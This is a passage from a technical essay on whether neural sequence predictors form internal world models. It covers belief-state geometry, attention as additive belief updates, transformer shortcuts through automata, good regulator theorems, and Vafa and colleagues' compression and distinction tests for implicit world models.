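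The researchers chose a different process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), to separate the two. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 0 if the first two were equal and 1 if they differed, and then starts again. No two tokens are correlated, and the pattern appears only among three. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. For instance, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the third bit will match the second if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1.

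In a transformer trained on RRXOR, a linear probe recovered the beliefs only when it received the activations of all layers together. That it could not recover them from the final layer alone fits the theory, since that layer only has to supply the next token and can drop everything else. Shai and colleagues then measured how far apart the probe placed pairs of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (*R²* = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but the match with distances between next-token predictions was much weaker (*R²* = 0.31).

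The 0.95 partly reflects the method, because the researchers fitted the probe to the beliefs, and combining the layers gave it more numbers to use. But RRXOR has only two tokens, so a network that kept only the next-token probability would hold a single number, and no linear probe could recover the arrangement of 36 beliefs in four dimensions from that. This is the study's best evidence that a transformer trained to predict the next token holds information about later ones.

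The theory does not require a network to represent its beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly, although its beliefs are not linearly readable. The linear representations found in trained networks are therefore an empirical finding about training.

A similar result holds in a setting closer to language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text in which researchers had planted an eight-state hidden variable. A linear probe, fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 others, recovered an optimal observer's beliefs, though with more noise.

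### How attention carries out the update

The belief update works through a sequence one token at a time, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how small transformers trained on Mess3 deal with this. An attention head can only add up contributions from earlier positions, each computed from the token at that position. The researchers therefore asked what belief one could build by starting from no information and adding a separate correction for each token:

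$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \Big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\Big]$$

Here *S_d* is the hidden state at the current position *d*, and *z_s* is the token at position *s*. Each bracket is the change in belief that one token would cause if the observer had seen only that token.

Older tokens count for less because the process may have changed state since. If *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, each step multiplies a token's influence by 1 − 3*x*. In one experiment *x* was 0.15, so the influence falls to 55% after one step, 30% after two and 17% after three. The trained network's attention weights followed this curve closely and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The attention head added up vectors that pointed in three directions, one for each token, towards the corners of the belief triangle.

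Adding corrections doesn't give the exact belief, because correct inference multiplies the evidence from different tokens and rescales the result, so each further A in a long run of A's should matter less. In that experiment, where the matching token had probability 0.6, the sum above approaches 93% for state A in a long run, while the correct belief settles at 82%. After the attention layer, the activations formed a different fractal from the true one, and it resembled the one the formula predicts. The MLP, the small network that follows attention, then bent this shape into nearly the correct one. The activations after attention matched the formula well when the matching token's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match grew worse outside that range.

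The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail to represent how tokens affect the prediction when *x* is greater than 1/3, which is hard to explain any other way. Above that value, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay put. This makes the factor 1 − 3*x* negative, so a token counts for a state at one step and against it at the next. A single head should not be able to reproduce this change of sign because attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head did perform worse on such processes. Those with two heads reached the predicted solution, in which the heads write in opposite directions and handle alternate distances.

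*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports similar addition on a different task. In 45 trained transformers, the activations after attention were almost exactly the sum of two terms, one for each of two tokens, with negligible interaction between them. Such parallel methods can be very accurate. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on hidden Markov sequences of 20 tokens. Within that length, its uncertainty differed from that of exact step-by-step inference by an average of 0.000075 bits. These results don't settle whether such a parallel calculation counts as simulation.

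Shai and colleagues had not tested whether their networks used the beliefs to make predictions. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback*, using data from two interacting processes, each of which received the other's output as its input. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about both processes almost perfectly, from separate parts of the residual stream. The researchers then replaced the belief about one process with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original next-token predictions and those an ideal observer would make with the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. The method did not work on every process they tried, and they measured only the next prediction, so it remains unclear whether editing a belief also changes the beliefs at later positions.

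### Worlds with many parts

Probabilities for three hidden states fit easily into 64 numbers, but probabilities for every possible board position would not fit into any residual stream. Shai and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a network trained on a real game must compress its beliefs. One way is to keep a separate belief for each part of the world. If two dice are independent, an observer needs only the six probabilities for each die and can multiply them to get the 36 joint probabilities.

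Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with five small processes running in parallel. They merged the five outputs at each step into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, and nothing in the data marked which part of a token came from which process. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so a belief about the joint state varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10. Larger networks, with room for the full joint belief, gave similar results.

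Separate beliefs lose no information as long as the parts remain independent once the observer has seen the token. The researchers also built processes where the parts do not remain independent, so separate beliefs make predictions worse. The networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only gradually. This suggests that a network may keep a simplified model of its world for some time even when a more complete one would lower the loss. As with Mess3, however, the belief about each part corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of that part's next output, so these experiments do not test whether networks track more than they need to predict the next token.

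### Walks on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines that question in a more spatial world. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and makes 20 moves, each left, right, up or down, and must finish at a given point. All paths that do so are equally likely. Transformers learned to predict the next move from up to the first eight moves.

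The chance of a move depends on how many ways there are to finish the walk after making it. If *N*(*τ*, *z*) is the number of paths of *τ* moves from position *z* to the endpoint, then

$$\Pr(\text{move } \Delta) = \frac{N(\tau - 1,\; z + \Delta)}{N(\tau,\; z)}$$

Suppose the endpoint is the centre and the walker stands four squares to the right of it with twelve moves left. Whatever route it took, its next move is left with probability 4/9, up or down with probability 2/9 each, and right with probability 1/9. On an open grid, the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves end at only 81 positions. Position and time are therefore a much smaller summary than the full sequence of moves, but still enough to predict the rest of the walk optimally.

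The study compared a walk that returns to the centre, a walk that ends at one of two points, and a walk around obstacles. In the third, obstacles block left and right moves at the centre and at the squares two steps to either side. At all three squares, the next move is up or down with equal probability, but the later moves differ because only one of the squares is the endpoint. Similarly, 10 and 01 in Zero-One-Random have the same next-token prediction but different predictions for later tokens.

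All the transformers reached essentially the lowest possible loss. Immediately after the first attention layer, their activations consisted almost entirely of a code for position and time, which still distinguished the three squares. The attention head gave equal weight to every earlier move, and the vectors for the four moves were arranged like the points of a compass, so averaging them gave the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves so far. A second part of the activations depended only on the number of moves and supplied the time.

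This code was nearly the same in networks trained on different walks. On a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling, the similarity of activations between the well-trained variants was 0.95 to 0.97, as high as between networks trained on the same walk. A one-layer network trained on the obstacle walk was less similar to the others, but its similarity stayed above 0.72. The networks' activations became less similar after the MLP, because each network turned the shared position code into the move probabilities for its own walk. For the pair that differed most, similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

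Many of the networks had only one layer, and in a one-layer transformer, later steps in the sequence cannot read what attention computed at earlier ones. Those networks recomputed the position from the raw moves at every step, so the extra detail at the three squares did not help later predictions. The study's explanation for why the networks represent the position is that averaging the moves takes little computation and discards their order, which leaves the position. Finding the position in a network is also a weaker result than finding a belief about a hidden state, because the position is just the sum of the moves in the input.

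The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These reached the same optimal loss, except for some of the smallest ones on the obstacle walk. By the proof given earlier, an optimal recurrent network has to distinguish the three squares in its memory, and linear probes recovered position and time from the memory vectors. But the recurrent networks had no separate stage for position and time, and mixed them with other information. Position and time accounted for 86–99% of the variation in the transformers' activations after attention, but only 48–79% in the recurrent networks.

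## Whether optimal prediction requires internal simulation

The one-layer transformers trained on grid walks predicted optimally without ever using one position to compute the next, so they did not simulate the walk in the strict sense. The theory of belief states allows this, because it concerns what an optimal predictor has to distinguish and not how it computes. To conclude that good predictors simulate the generating process, we need an argument with four premises:

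1. The best prediction after any sequence depends on the belief state.
2. There are too many possible sequences for a network to store an answer for each one.
3. The cheapest method that works for all of them is to represent the world state and update it with every token.
4. Training finds that method.

Mathematics supports the claim about belief states, and arithmetic supports the claim about storage. The argument is weakest in its claims about computation and training, which depend on the network and the data.

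### What an optimal predictor may forget

An ideal observer's belief state is always enough for the best prediction, but a predictor may not need all of it. Hong proved what can go, for a network that computes each prediction from an internal vector *z*. If *z* determines the true probabilities of the next token, some way of reading it out reaches the minimum loss, whatever else about the past *z* leaves out. If *z* does not determine them, no readout can reach the minimum, however complicated it is. The smallest possible excess is then

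$$\mathbb{E}\left[KL\big(\pi \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(z)\big)\right]$$

where *π* stands for the true probabilities after a given past, and *π̄*(*z*) is their average over all the pasts that leave the same vector.

In Zero-One-Random, suppose a network has a distinct vector for "about to emit 0" but stores "about to emit 1" and "about to flip the coin" as the same vector. The best prediction from that shared vector gives 1 a probability of 3/4. The loss is then 0.42 bits on every fixed 1, where it could be zero, and an average of 1.21 bits on coin flips, where the minimum is one. Overall loss rises from 0.333 to 0.541 bits per token, and no later layer can lower it if the shared vector is its only input.

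Hong also constructed a vector that supports perfect predictions but not an accurate internal simulation. One part of it determines the next token's probabilities, and the other wanders at random without affecting the tokens. If the network runs the vector forward without reading new tokens, the expected squared error in the wandering part grows in proportion to the number of steps. A perfect next-token loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's internal state would stay accurate if the network ran without new tokens.

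### Counting sequences against parameters

A complete table of answers would also predict optimally, without simulating anything. The usual reply is that no network is large enough to hold one. Take three tasks from the experiments below: tracking whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, tracking the order of three objects as someone shuffles them, and doing the same with five objects. Suppose a network has 160 million 32-bit parameters, or 5.12 billion bits in total, and needs a separate entry for every possible input sequence of a given length.

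| Task | Possible inputs at each step | Sequences of length 100 | Length at which the table no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd number of 1s | 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 33 |
| Order of three objects | 6 | 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 12 |
| Order of five objects | 120 | 8.3 × 10²⁰⁷ | 5 |

The full table is therefore feasible only for very short sequences or very small worlds. The grid walks are small enough, since a table for all 65,536 sequences of eight moves would need only about 200,000 probabilities.

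Storing the training data takes far less capacity than storing every possible sequence. For 900,000 sequences of 100 shuffles of five objects, recording the order after every shuffle takes about 620 million bits, an eighth of what this network could hold. The network is therefore large enough to memorise all its training data. Accuracy on new sequences is better evidence of a general method, because there are so many possible sequences that almost no long test sequence can have appeared in training.

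*Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) describes a transformer with 300 million parameters, trained on sequences that each came from a different, randomly drawn program so that stored answers would be useless. Each program had a few dozen hidden numbers that changed from step to step, and it emitted one byte at a time. The training data contained no human language, but when the researchers gave the network Wikipedia text in six languages, its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context.

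Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich note that the optimal predictor for one of these programs maintains probabilities for the hidden numbers, given the output so far. It also has to infer which program is producing that output. Their results support the claims about belief states and storage, but we can't tell from accurate predictions alone how the network arrives at them.

Many methods lie between a full table and a simulation. A network could store answers for short, common patterns and combine them, as some researchers believe networks trained on Othello do. It could also compute a small summary of the whole sequence, such as the number of 1s, without forming the intermediate states. The number of possible sequences doesn't rule out either method.

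### Carrying a state and recomputing it

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) contrasts recurrent networks, which carry a compressed state forward, with transformers, which can access earlier tokens directly.

For recurrent networks, a fairly strong form of the argument holds. As the last section showed, an optimal recurrent network must leave different memory vectors after pasts that have different futures. Its memory vector *h* therefore determines the causal state, which we can write as *c*(*h*). Let *U* be the correct rule for updating the causal state when a token *x* arrives, and *f* the network's own update. The memory has to be right after the next token too, so

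$$c\big(f(h, x)\big) = U\big(c(h), x\big)$$

This resembles Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's equation for a faithful model. An optimal recurrent network must update a predictive state correctly, but that state includes only the parts of the world that affect the tokens.

The equation does not specify how the network computes its predictions. The function *c* could be too complicated for any reasonable probe to find. The memory could even store just the list of tokens so far, with all the computation happening in the output stage. A limited memory cannot store the full list once the sequence is long enough. For example, 64 numbers of 16 bits each can hold at most 1,024 random bits.

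A transformer can start again from the list of tokens at each position. Its fixed number of layers limits it, because it can't use one layer for each update of a long sequence.

### Shortcuts through automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out how a transformer can get around this limit. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

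$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here *q* is the state, *σ* the input and *δ* the rule. Nothing is random, so the starting state and the inputs determine every later state. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They also exclude solutions that need enormously wide layers, such as the table of answers.

The simplest example is a light switch that starts off. An input of 1 flips the switch and an input of 0 leaves it alone. For the inputs 101101, step-by-step simulation gives on, on, off, on, on, off. A transformer can get the last answer in a single layer. An attention head that weights all six inputs equally computes their average, 4/6, which together with the length gives four 1s. The small network after the attention head then determines that four is even, so the switch is off, without using the switch's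 state after the fifth input.

Counting is not enough when the order of the inputs matters, as it does for most shuffles. For example, three objects might start in the order ABC and undergo two kinds of shuffle. *Swap* exchanges the first two objects, and *cycle* moves the first object to the end. For the sequence swap, cycle, swap, cycle, a simulation would compute BAC, ACB, CAB and ABC.

The shortcut combines the shuffles with each other instead of tracking the objects through each one. A swap followed by a cycle has the same effect as exchanging the last two objects, whatever order they were in. The four shuffles therefore reduce to two exchanges of the last two objects, which cancel out and leave ABC. This takes two rounds instead of four steps, and each further round doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles. Liu and colleagues proved that a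 transformer can do this for every automaton, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with sequence length.

One could reasonably call this a parallel simulation, because it applies the real rules and arrives at the real state. But its intermediate results are changes to the world, such as "exchange the last two", rather than successive states of the world. If a researcher edited such a network's representation of the board after one move, as in the test suggested earlier, the edit might have no effect at the next move, even though the network's predictions follow from the true rules.

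### What a fixed number of layers prevents

Some automata need even less. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can track a large class of them, called solvable automata, with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the sequence length. A classic theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks each one down into counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps and memory cells that keep the last value written to them. One layer can handle either kind of component. Two layers are enough to track a walker who moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end, however long the line or the walk.

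Shuffles of three objects belong to the solvable class, because counters that track swaps and cycles are enough to determine the final order, but shuffles of five objects do not. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track an automaton outside this class at every length, provided that the transformer's width grows at most polynomially with the length and its numerical precision at most logarithmically. The proof depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of computational problems, are different. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates can solve, and NC¹ contains those that logarithmic-depth circuits with simpler gates can solve.

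This limit applies to sequences of unbounded length. A transformer with enough layers to track 100 shuffles of five objects needs only about one more round of combining to track 200. A model can also avoid the limit by writing out its intermediate results as tokens, because it reads each one back in with a fresh pass through all its layers. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, with attention biased towards recent tokens, and the transformers learned the step-by-step solution.

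Without that help, the transformers learned shortcuts. The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random input sequences of length 100 from 19 automata, with the correct state after every input as the target. The best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, including shuffles of five objects, and the more complex automata needed more layers. Most other runs of this kind would have a less informative target, so the researchers also trained networks to output only a partial observation of the state. For five shuffled objects, the target was a single entry of the current arrangement, and accuracy still reached 99.6%.

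A network that counts 1s has to learn separately which counts are even, and in random strings of 100 bits the count falls between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time, so training includes few examples of other counts. Consistent with this, accuracy on the light-switch task fell when Liu and colleagues tested networks that used shortcuts on strings with unusually many or few 1s, and it dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Recurrent networks of a type called LSTM stayed perfect on both tests. They had to learn only what each input does to the switch, and every training sequence contained many examples of that. The shortcuts are evidence against the claim that updating a state takes the least computation in every network, but the LSTM results show that updating can keep predictions accurate on strings unlike those in training.

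### How language models track shuffled objects

In most cases, Liu and colleagues did not establish which shortcuts their networks used. Li, Guo and Andreas examined this for shuffles of three and five objects in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025). They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles and trained language models, mostly a 160-million-parameter version of the open model Pythia, to output the objects' order after every shuffle. That order is the world state itself, so this training should do more than next-token prediction to encourage a network to represent the state.

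The researchers first worked out how different methods would show up in the network's activations. If the network simulated one shuffle per layer, a probe at the fifth layer would recover the correct order only near the start of the sequence, and each further layer would add one more position. If it combined neighbouring shuffles, the number of positions where the probe succeeded would double at each layer. The researchers also ran pairs of sequences that differed only in their first shuffle, and transplanted activations for the early positions from one run to the other. In a network that combined shuffles, they would have to transplant a stretch twice as long at each deeper layer to change the final answer.

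Both tests suggested that the trained networks relied on combining, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of them. The networks fell into two groups. One used something like the method of repeated pairing. The other first ruled out half of the possible orders with a simpler computation, then used a similar pairing method to choose among the rest.

The simpler computation uses *parity*, which is whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of two-object exchanges. In the example above, "swap" is odd and "cycle" is even, because moving the first of three objects to the end takes two exchanges. The sequence swap, cycle, swap, cycle contains two odd shuffles, so it is even overall, and only ABC, BCA and CAB remain possible. Finding the parity is the same problem as the light switch. In the networks that used parity, early attention heads picked out the odd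 shuffles, and a probe could read the parity several layers before it could read the full order. For three objects, the final activations formed a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other.

Networks that used only pairing generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Those that used parity still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full order wrong, which suggests that the second stage was less reliable. The researchers suspect that this stage relied partly on memorisation or heuristics.

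Li, Guo and Andreas caution that their tests can rule out a method but cannot prove that a network follows one exactly. They also leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary text. Even so, these networks computed the correct world state for sequences they had never seen, apparently without computing the states in between.

### What training finds

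The same study is relevant to the claim that training finds the best general method, because it suggests that the task alone doesn't determine which method a network learns. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn pure pairing if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity method if they had not. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed the mechanism. The researchers could also get models to use the parity method by first training them to predict parity.

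Training can be unreliable even when a good solution exists. Liu and colleagues saw large differences between runs on the same automaton, and some networks lost accuracy as training continued. Yet the success of the best runs is surprising, because training has to search for structure, and similar search problems are known to be extremely hard in the worst case.

A network may also lack room for every useful part of the state. Kejun Liu studied an extreme case in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026). Each world consisted of two numbers, one for a system of interest and one for its surroundings. At every step, each new value was a weighted sum of the current values plus random noise. A network saw both numbers, compressed them into one, and was trained to make that one predictable from its previous value.

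Kejun Liu trained 2,695 networks, five on each of 539 versions of this world, and measured how much of the compressed number's sensitivity was to the system rather than its surroundings. A *fidelity* of 1 means the number depended only on the system, and 0 means it depended only on the surroundings. The average was 0.49, and only 2.5% of the versions exceeded 0.70. Fidelity was lowest when the system's current state had little effect on its next one and the surroundings changed slowly. In a related calculation where 100 numbers described the surroundings, the best linear compression ignored the system almost completely.

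Kejun Liu concludes that predictive training tracks whatever is easiest to predict and that extra capacity doesn't help. Liu's experiment gives only limited support for applying this to language models, because its networks generate their own prediction targets. Hong proved that a network can minimize this kind of loss by always producing the same vector, even though token predictions from that vector could reflect only overall token frequencies. A next-token loss rules out this solution because the tokens come from outside the network.

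The worked example in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* shows a mild form of the problem. The system *s* and surroundings *e* follow

$$s_{t+1} = 0.05\,s_t - 0.90\,e_t + \text{noise}, \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.98\,e_t + \text{noise}$$

Because *e* changes slowly, *s* stays close to −*e*, and their sum stays close to zero. The best linear compression is roughly 0.72*s* + 0.69*e*. Its variance is 0.074, compared with 2.3 for *s* and 2.5 for *e*, and its average squared prediction error is also 0.074. Knowing the previous value therefore hardly helps predict the next one, and the compression scores well mainly because it barely varies. It also gives slightly more weight to the system (*s*) than to the surroundings (*e*), although the surroundings should dominate according to the theorem it is meant to prove.

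A second experiment comes closer to ordinary prediction. Recurrent networks learned to predict an oscillator pushed by slowly changing surroundings. The surroundings dominated the networks' memory in 55% of cases when the loss covered both the oscillator and the surroundings, but in 24% when it covered only the oscillator. With the narrower loss, prediction errors also no longer grew when the surroundings began to behave differently. Some information about the surroundings was still useful, since they affect the oscillator. For a next-token predictor, the tokens determine what the loss covers. If the predictor has too little capacity to represent everything, Hong's formula gives how much each omission increases the loss, and the feature whose omission increases it least may be the one a researcher hoped to find.

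### The good regulator theorem

A different kind of argument is meant to show that success requires a model, regardless of the network or how it was trained. The best-known version, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), is about control. They considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, where each event and response together produce an outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

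If an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event in ways that led to different outcomes, shifting probability from one response to the other could make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy. This is impossible because an optimal regulator already minimizes that entropy. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep just one of them without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that assigns a single response to each event in this way a model of the system.

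Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. In a house that is always too cold, the best regulator might be a heater that never switches off. It assigns the same response to every kind of weather, so it satisfies the theorem, but its behavior carries no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other optimal regulators need not be models, and called these unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model.

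*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result with a different notion of model. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change consistently with its sensory input. The beliefs depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent, and they may be trivial, as they would be for the heater.

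John Wentworth proposed a more demanding version in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), in which a regulator receives information about the system, stores part of it, and only later learns its task. Suppose that whenever two pieces of information imply different probabilities for the system's state, they require different actions in at least one possible task. An optimal regulator must then store everything the information reveals about the system, according to the discussion of Wentworth's post.

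This is close to the proof for recurrent networks, where the memory has to work for every continuation and the later tokens determine which distinctions matter. It does not require this of a transformer, because a transformer still has the original information when the task arrives.

### What theorems about agents leave open

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. For every goal made of up to *n* successive steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate *P̂* of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another, with

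$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, this estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two bets. The agent can bet that an action will lead to a certain state at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more than *k* times, and its first move reveals which bet it has taken. If the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten attempts, "more than 2" is the better bet when *k* is 2, with a 62% chance of winning. When *k* is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches bets between *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, which puts the probability near 0.3. With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.07.

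Richens and colleagues also proved that the conclusion fails for agents that care only about the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent chooses optimally, we may be unable to infer anything certain about the transition probabilities from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result for agents with longer goals to those that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state.

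None of this transfers directly to a network that only predicts sequences, because such a network pursues no goals and so has no success rate from which to derive anything. If its tokens were the full states of the world, the result would also be trivial, because an optimal predictor would already output the transition probabilities. The difficult case is when the tokens reveal the state only indirectly.

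Agents and predictors also have to be right about different situations. An agent that can reach its goals from anywhere needs to know what each action does in each state. A predictor's loss is measured only on the sequences in its data. A network trained on chess games between players who never sacrifice a queen could reach the minimum loss and still be wrong about what happens after a queen sacrifice.

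*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if agents bet on the results of actions and lose little on average, their memory must distinguish pasts that call for clearly different bets. A transformer that keeps every token meets this requirement before it computes anything, because different pasts give different lists of tokens.

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the information contained in an agent's choices, not whether the agent uses a model to plan. An agent that looked up the right action for every history and goal in a table would satisfy the theorem as well as one that simulated the consequences of its actions.

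## Why nearly optimal prediction proves less

The proof that an optimal recurrent network must track the causal state assumes perfect predictions, which no trained network makes. A nearly perfect predictor need not have a nearly correct model of the world, because a predictor can score very well while keeping no information about the world state.

### What exact prediction recovers

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied worlds that are automata, where only some tokens are legal in each state. The automaton's *language* is the set of sequences in which every token is legal where it occurs. A model allows a token if it gives it a probability above zero. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model generates exactly the automaton's language if and only if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every sequence in the language.

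The proof goes through a sequence one token at a time. A sequence belongs to the language if each token is legal after the ones before it, and the model can generate the sequence if it allows each token at that point. If the model and the automaton agree at every step, they therefore agree on the whole sequence. Conversely, if the model is wrong about one token after one valid beginning, they disagree on the sequence formed by adding that token.

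A language determines the smallest automaton that produces it, apart from the names of the states. Someone who could query such a model after every valid beginning could therefore work out the world's states and rules from the model's outputs. The theorem doesn't concern the network's internal workings, so a table of answers would also satisfy it.

The condition is hard to meet because it covers every valid beginning, including those that never occur in the training data. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can be guaranteed to identify an automaton's exact language from valid examples alone.

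### A predictor that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the approximate case with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and, in this example, 1,000 rows. They can choose any column that is not full, and they play until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Each token is the number of the chosen column. The legal moves depend only on how many disks each column holds, so the world state is seven counts from 0 to 1,000.

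Consider a predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It keeps no information about the board, but it can make an illegal move only if some column is full. Of the 1,001 possible counts for a column, 1,000 leave room for another disk. The share of boards with no full column is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

On 99.3% of possible boards, every move that this predictor could choose is legal.

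Full columns are more common in actual games than among all possible boards, because every game ends with the columns filling up. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the first column fills after about 6,700 of the 7,000 moves, so about 4% of moves come after that. If we sampled a move from the predictor at every turn, about 1.5% of the sampled moves would be illegal.

The loss hardly reveals the problem either. When *k* columns remain open, the optimal predictor gives each of them a probability of 1/*k*, so the predictor that ignores the board pays an extra log(7/*k*):

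| Open columns | Chance of an illegal move | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 14% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 57% | 1.22 |
| 1 | 86% | 2.81 |

Near the end of the game the predictor is almost always wrong, but averaged over a whole random game, its loss is only about 0.03 bits per move above the minimum of about 2.77. A predictor with no information about the world state therefore comes within about 1.2% of the lowest possible loss.

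### How little rare cases add to the loss

The same arithmetic applies to any sequence. If a type of context makes up a fraction *f* of all contexts, and the model's predictions there have an average divergence *d* from the true probabilities, those predictions add *f* × *d* to the loss. Suppose one context in 10,000 has only one possible next token, and the model gives that token a probability of 1/1,024. The divergence is 10 bits, but it adds only 0.001 bits per token to the average loss.

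The predictor from the first section tracked the state of the Zero-One-Random process perfectly but gave 0 a probability of 0.8 on each coin flip. That mistake raised its loss by 0.107 bits per token, about a hundred times as much as in the case above. The size of the excess loss is therefore a poor guide to how well a model represents the world. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that a good overall compression rate likewise does not guarantee accurate probabilities after each beginning of a sequence.

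A model can also put a little probability on illegal tokens and still predict almost optimally. If it puts 1% of its probability on them and divides the rest correctly, its loss is only 0.0145 bits per token above the minimum. But if it generates 100 tokens, the chance that at least one is illegal is 63%.

Rare cases have little influence on training too, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the same average. A network can still get them right if it uses one general rule for common and rare cases, since it can learn that rule from the common ones. We can't tell from the excess loss alone whether it has learned such a rule.

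### Testing longer continuations

A better test has to look beyond the next token. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in automata theory, implies that any two states of the smallest automaton for a language differ in at least one continuation, which is legal from one state and illegal from the other. Computational mechanics defines its causal states in a similar way, but compares the probabilities of continuations and not only which ones are possible.

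Sometimes only a very long continuation separates two states. In cumulative Connect-4, it takes 1,000 consecutive disks in the first column to separate an empty board from one that already has a disk there, because only the empty board has room for all of them. Checking only the next legal moves would miss the difference.

Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea. They treat a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. The *compression* measure tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The *distinction* measure tests whether, for two sequences that lead to different states, the model correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

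On a board with two columns, L and R, and three rows, the openings LR and RL both leave one disk in each column. If a model accepts LLRR after LR but rejects it after RL, it fails the compression test for this pair.

The openings LL and LR illustrate distinction. After LL, there is room for one more disk in the left column and three in the right. After LR, each column has room for two. Exactly four continuations are legal after LL but break the rules after LR at their last move, and not before: RRR, LRRR, RLRR and RRLR. Suppose a model correctly accepts RRR and LRRR only after LL, but accepts the other two after both openings. Its *recall* is 2/4, because it identifies two of the four continuations that are legal only after LL. Its *precision* is 1 if these two are the only continuations it accepts after LL and rejects after LR, because both really are legal only after LL.

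Neither measure is enough alone. The predictor that ignores the board passes every compression test because it accepts every continuation of every sequence, but its recall is zero. A model that treated every sequence of moves as a separate state could tell different boards apart but fail to recognise the same board when two sequences lead to it. Testing longer continuations also matters in practice. One of the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes scored 100% on compression with continuations of one token, but 50% on the full test.

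A low compression score can come from fairly few errors, because Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each test and counted a single mismatch as failure. Balogh and Jelasity object that the choice of probability threshold is ad hoc. With a 1% threshold, a token with probability 1.1% after one sequence and 0.9% after another would count as a mismatch, although the predictions are almost the same.

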